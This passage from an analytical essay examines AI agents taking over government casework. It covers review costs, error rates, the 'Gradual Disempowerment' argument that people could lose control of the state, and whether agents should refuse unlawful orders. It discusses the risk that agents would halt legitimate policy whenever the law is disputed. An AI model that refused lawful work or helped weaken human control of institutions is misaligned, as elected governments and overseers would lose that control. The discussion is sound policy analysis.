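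At the last step, none of the conditions is met in any individual case. The office would resemble a system-level bureaucracy, except that the agent would also handle the objections that Dutch officials continued to handle themselves. An EU border post could not lawfully reach this step, because software is not allowed to refuse entry there.

Returning to human decision-making would be hardest in this scenario. French police at Dover were able to suspend biometric checks in May 2026 because officers there still knew how to examine a passport. A benefits office that had let its caseworkers go would need to hire new ones, with nobody to train them. It would also need written instructions for work that, for years, only the AI agent had done. By then, other agencies' systems might depend on the agent's immediate answers.

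The conditions can disappear in a different order. Australia's aged-care assessors have the information and the time but not the power to change a funding level. Parliament could restore that power with one amendment, because the assessors still visit applicants every day.

### What it costs to look at every case

Money pushes an office from each step towards the next. If a full-time official works 1,600 hours a year:

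staff needed = cases × minutes per case ÷ 60 ÷ 1,600

For an agency with 1,000,000 cases a year:

| Review | Full-time staff |
|---|---|
| Every case, ten minutes each | 104 |
| Every case, one minute each | 10 |
| 5 percent of cases, ten minutes each | 5 |
| A random 1 percent, ten minutes each | 1 |

Cutting the review from ten minutes to one saves about 94 posts. If each post costs €70,000 a year, that is roughly €6.60 a case. A manager who wants to keep the ten minutes has to justify that expense in every budget, usually without knowing how many errors the extra time prevents. Al Gergawi's aim of a tenfold increase in capacity implies a similar cut in the time an employee has for each case, for example from 40 minutes to four.

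The cheapest safeguard in the table is also one of the most useful. If the agent had an error rate of 2 percent, one official who read 10,000 random cases and recognised every error would find about 200 wrong decisions. That sample is large enough to estimate the error rate well, but the review would not help the other 19,800 people who received wrong decisions. A small staff also could not take over in an emergency. If the ten officials who give each case one minute spent ten minutes instead, they could review fewer than 100,000 cases a year.

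How much damage agent-run government does depends on how reliable the agents are. If a claim takes 20 steps, such as requesting a bank statement or matching a name, and an agent gets each step right 99 percent of the time, it will complete about 82 percent of claims without an error (0.99 to the power of 20), assuming that errors are independent and the agent never corrects them. At 99.9 percent per step the figure is 98 percent, which still leaves about 20,000 faulty claims in a million. An agent that checks its work will do better, but an early mistake carried into later steps may be hard to spot.

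There is little public evidence on how agents perform in real casework. The British checks of asylum summaries in 2026 covered only one step, and 22 percent of the sampled summaries failed. The research organisation METR tests agents on longer tasks, mostly in software, and measures the length of the tasks they can complete half the time. In its 2025 study, the tasks they could complete 80 percent of the time were only about a fifth as long. By 2026 agents could complete far longer tasks, but a benefits office could not use an agent that failed on a fifth of its claims.

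### Gradual disempowerment

If AI agents became reliable enough, a government could do without most of its staff. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of the state this way without any AI system seizing power.

The argument starts from the largely indisputable premise that states depend on people. A government needs officials to run its administration, workers to pay taxes and soldiers to fight, and most of its rules work only because people comply voluntarily. Even autocrats need some acquiescence from the people they rule.

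The next premise is that this dependence gives staff and citizens influence beyond any votes they have. Kulveit and colleagues draw on the historical sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that states became more responsive because they relied on their populations. A government that needs skilled workers and a motivated army has a reason to build schools and extend political rights. This is plausible, but the effect is hard to measure because rights also spread through wars, protest and changing ideas.

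The UAE levies no personal income tax and recruits most of its workforce abroad, so it depends on its citizens less than most states do. Its citizens have little formal say over who governs them, as the premise would predict, yet the state provides for them generously. People who are no longer needed may lose influence long before they lose comfort. Kulveit and colleagues draw a similar distinction when discussing the economy, between relative disempowerment, in which people stay prosperous but have less influence, and absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs.

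The last premise is that AI can remove the dependence. Earlier machines took over particular tasks and left people to do the rest, whereas AI might replace human thinking in almost every role. Institutions that kept people in each decision would be slower than their rivals and would come under pressure to do without them. This is the least certain of the premises. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they combine the gradual loss of human influence with an assumption of uninterrupted progress in AI.

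Kulveit and colleagues go on to conclude that losses of human influence in the economy, culture and the state would reinforce one another, become effectively irreversible and could even end in human extinction. Each added step in the argument makes that conclusion less certain. The narrower claim about the state requires far fewer assumptions. Even if the wider conclusion is wrong, a government that can collect taxes, pay benefits and detain people with a few hundred technicians has fewer people to persuade before it does something wrong.

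### Officials who refuse

Schmitz and Bryson argue that a human has to remain answerable for what an AI system does. In the sociologist Max Weber's account, an ideal official carries out an order as if it agreed with his own convictions, and in return takes little blame for it. This arrangement works only with people because it relies on their wish for promotion and fear of punishment. An AI system has no career to lose, so punishing it achieves nothing.

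Schmitz and Bryson warn that without officials who question instructions, a bureaucracy may be less able to resist extreme policies, including formally legitimate ones. They would still allow AI in government if clear lines of human accountability remain, staff can verify that it works, and it does not weaken the bureaucracy's legitimacy or long-term stability.

An obvious objection is that officials' consciences have often failed as a safeguard. Dutch officials registered Jewish residents for the German occupiers in 1941, most without protest. Several employees at the agency that ran Robodebt objected to the scheme, but it continued for years.

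But a few refusals can matter if an order needs many people. Suppose an unlawful order requires 500 officials, and each has a 1 percent chance of openly refusing. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one refuses is:

1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 99 percent

If the order requires only five engineers, the chance falls to about 5 percent. Real officials copy one another, so the first figure is too high. A refusal may also only delay the order. In October 1973 President Nixon ordered the dismissal of the prosecutor investigating Watergate. The attorney general and his deputy refused and lost their posts, and the next in line carried out the order. But their refusal made the dismissal a public scandal, and Nixon had to accept a new prosecutor within two weeks.

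Courts and elections can also stop an unlawful policy, even if no caseworker dares to resist it. Agents may make courts more effective, because a single ruling could change every later decision as soon as technicians update the software. But courts need someone to bring a case and voters need to know what is happening, and both often learn of abuses from people inside the government. Dutch courts also accepted the ruinous reading of the childcare law for years. The UAE has fewer of these protections. The Decoder's *The UAE wants half its government run by autonomous AI agents* notes that the country lacks democratic checks and has limited press freedom.

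More hopefully, developers could build agents to refuse illegal instructions. Such an agent would have no pension to lose by refusing, and it could apply the same standard in every office. In clear cases, such as an order to delete evidence before a court hearing, this might work better than relying on officials to refuse.

Cases where the law is disputed are harder. Lawyers gave the Australian government conflicting opinions on Robodebt, and American judges still disagree about mandatory detention. An AI agent that stopped whenever the law was doubtful would block policies that elected governments are entitled to pursue.

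A government that controls the software could also stop it from refusing orders in every office with one update, whereas replacing 500 officials who refuse takes time and attracts attention. A body outside the ministry would therefore need to oversee the safeguard. For example, a court could be required to approve any changes to it and receive a report of each refusal.

Finally, adoption may be much slower than governments announce. Manish Ranjan, an analyst quoted by Computer Weekly, expects the UAE to take several years to redesign workflows and policies, although it already has most of the computing infrastructure it needs. Most governments are less prepared. German officials interviewed by Schmitz and colleagues described data-protection and security units that can veto a project. The researchers add that agents will have to work with old systems and processes that are still partly manual.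 A ministry that takes ten years to move from having agents draft decisions to having staff handle only exceptions will have time to measure its agents' errors, but many of the caseworkers who could do the job without agents will retire during that period.
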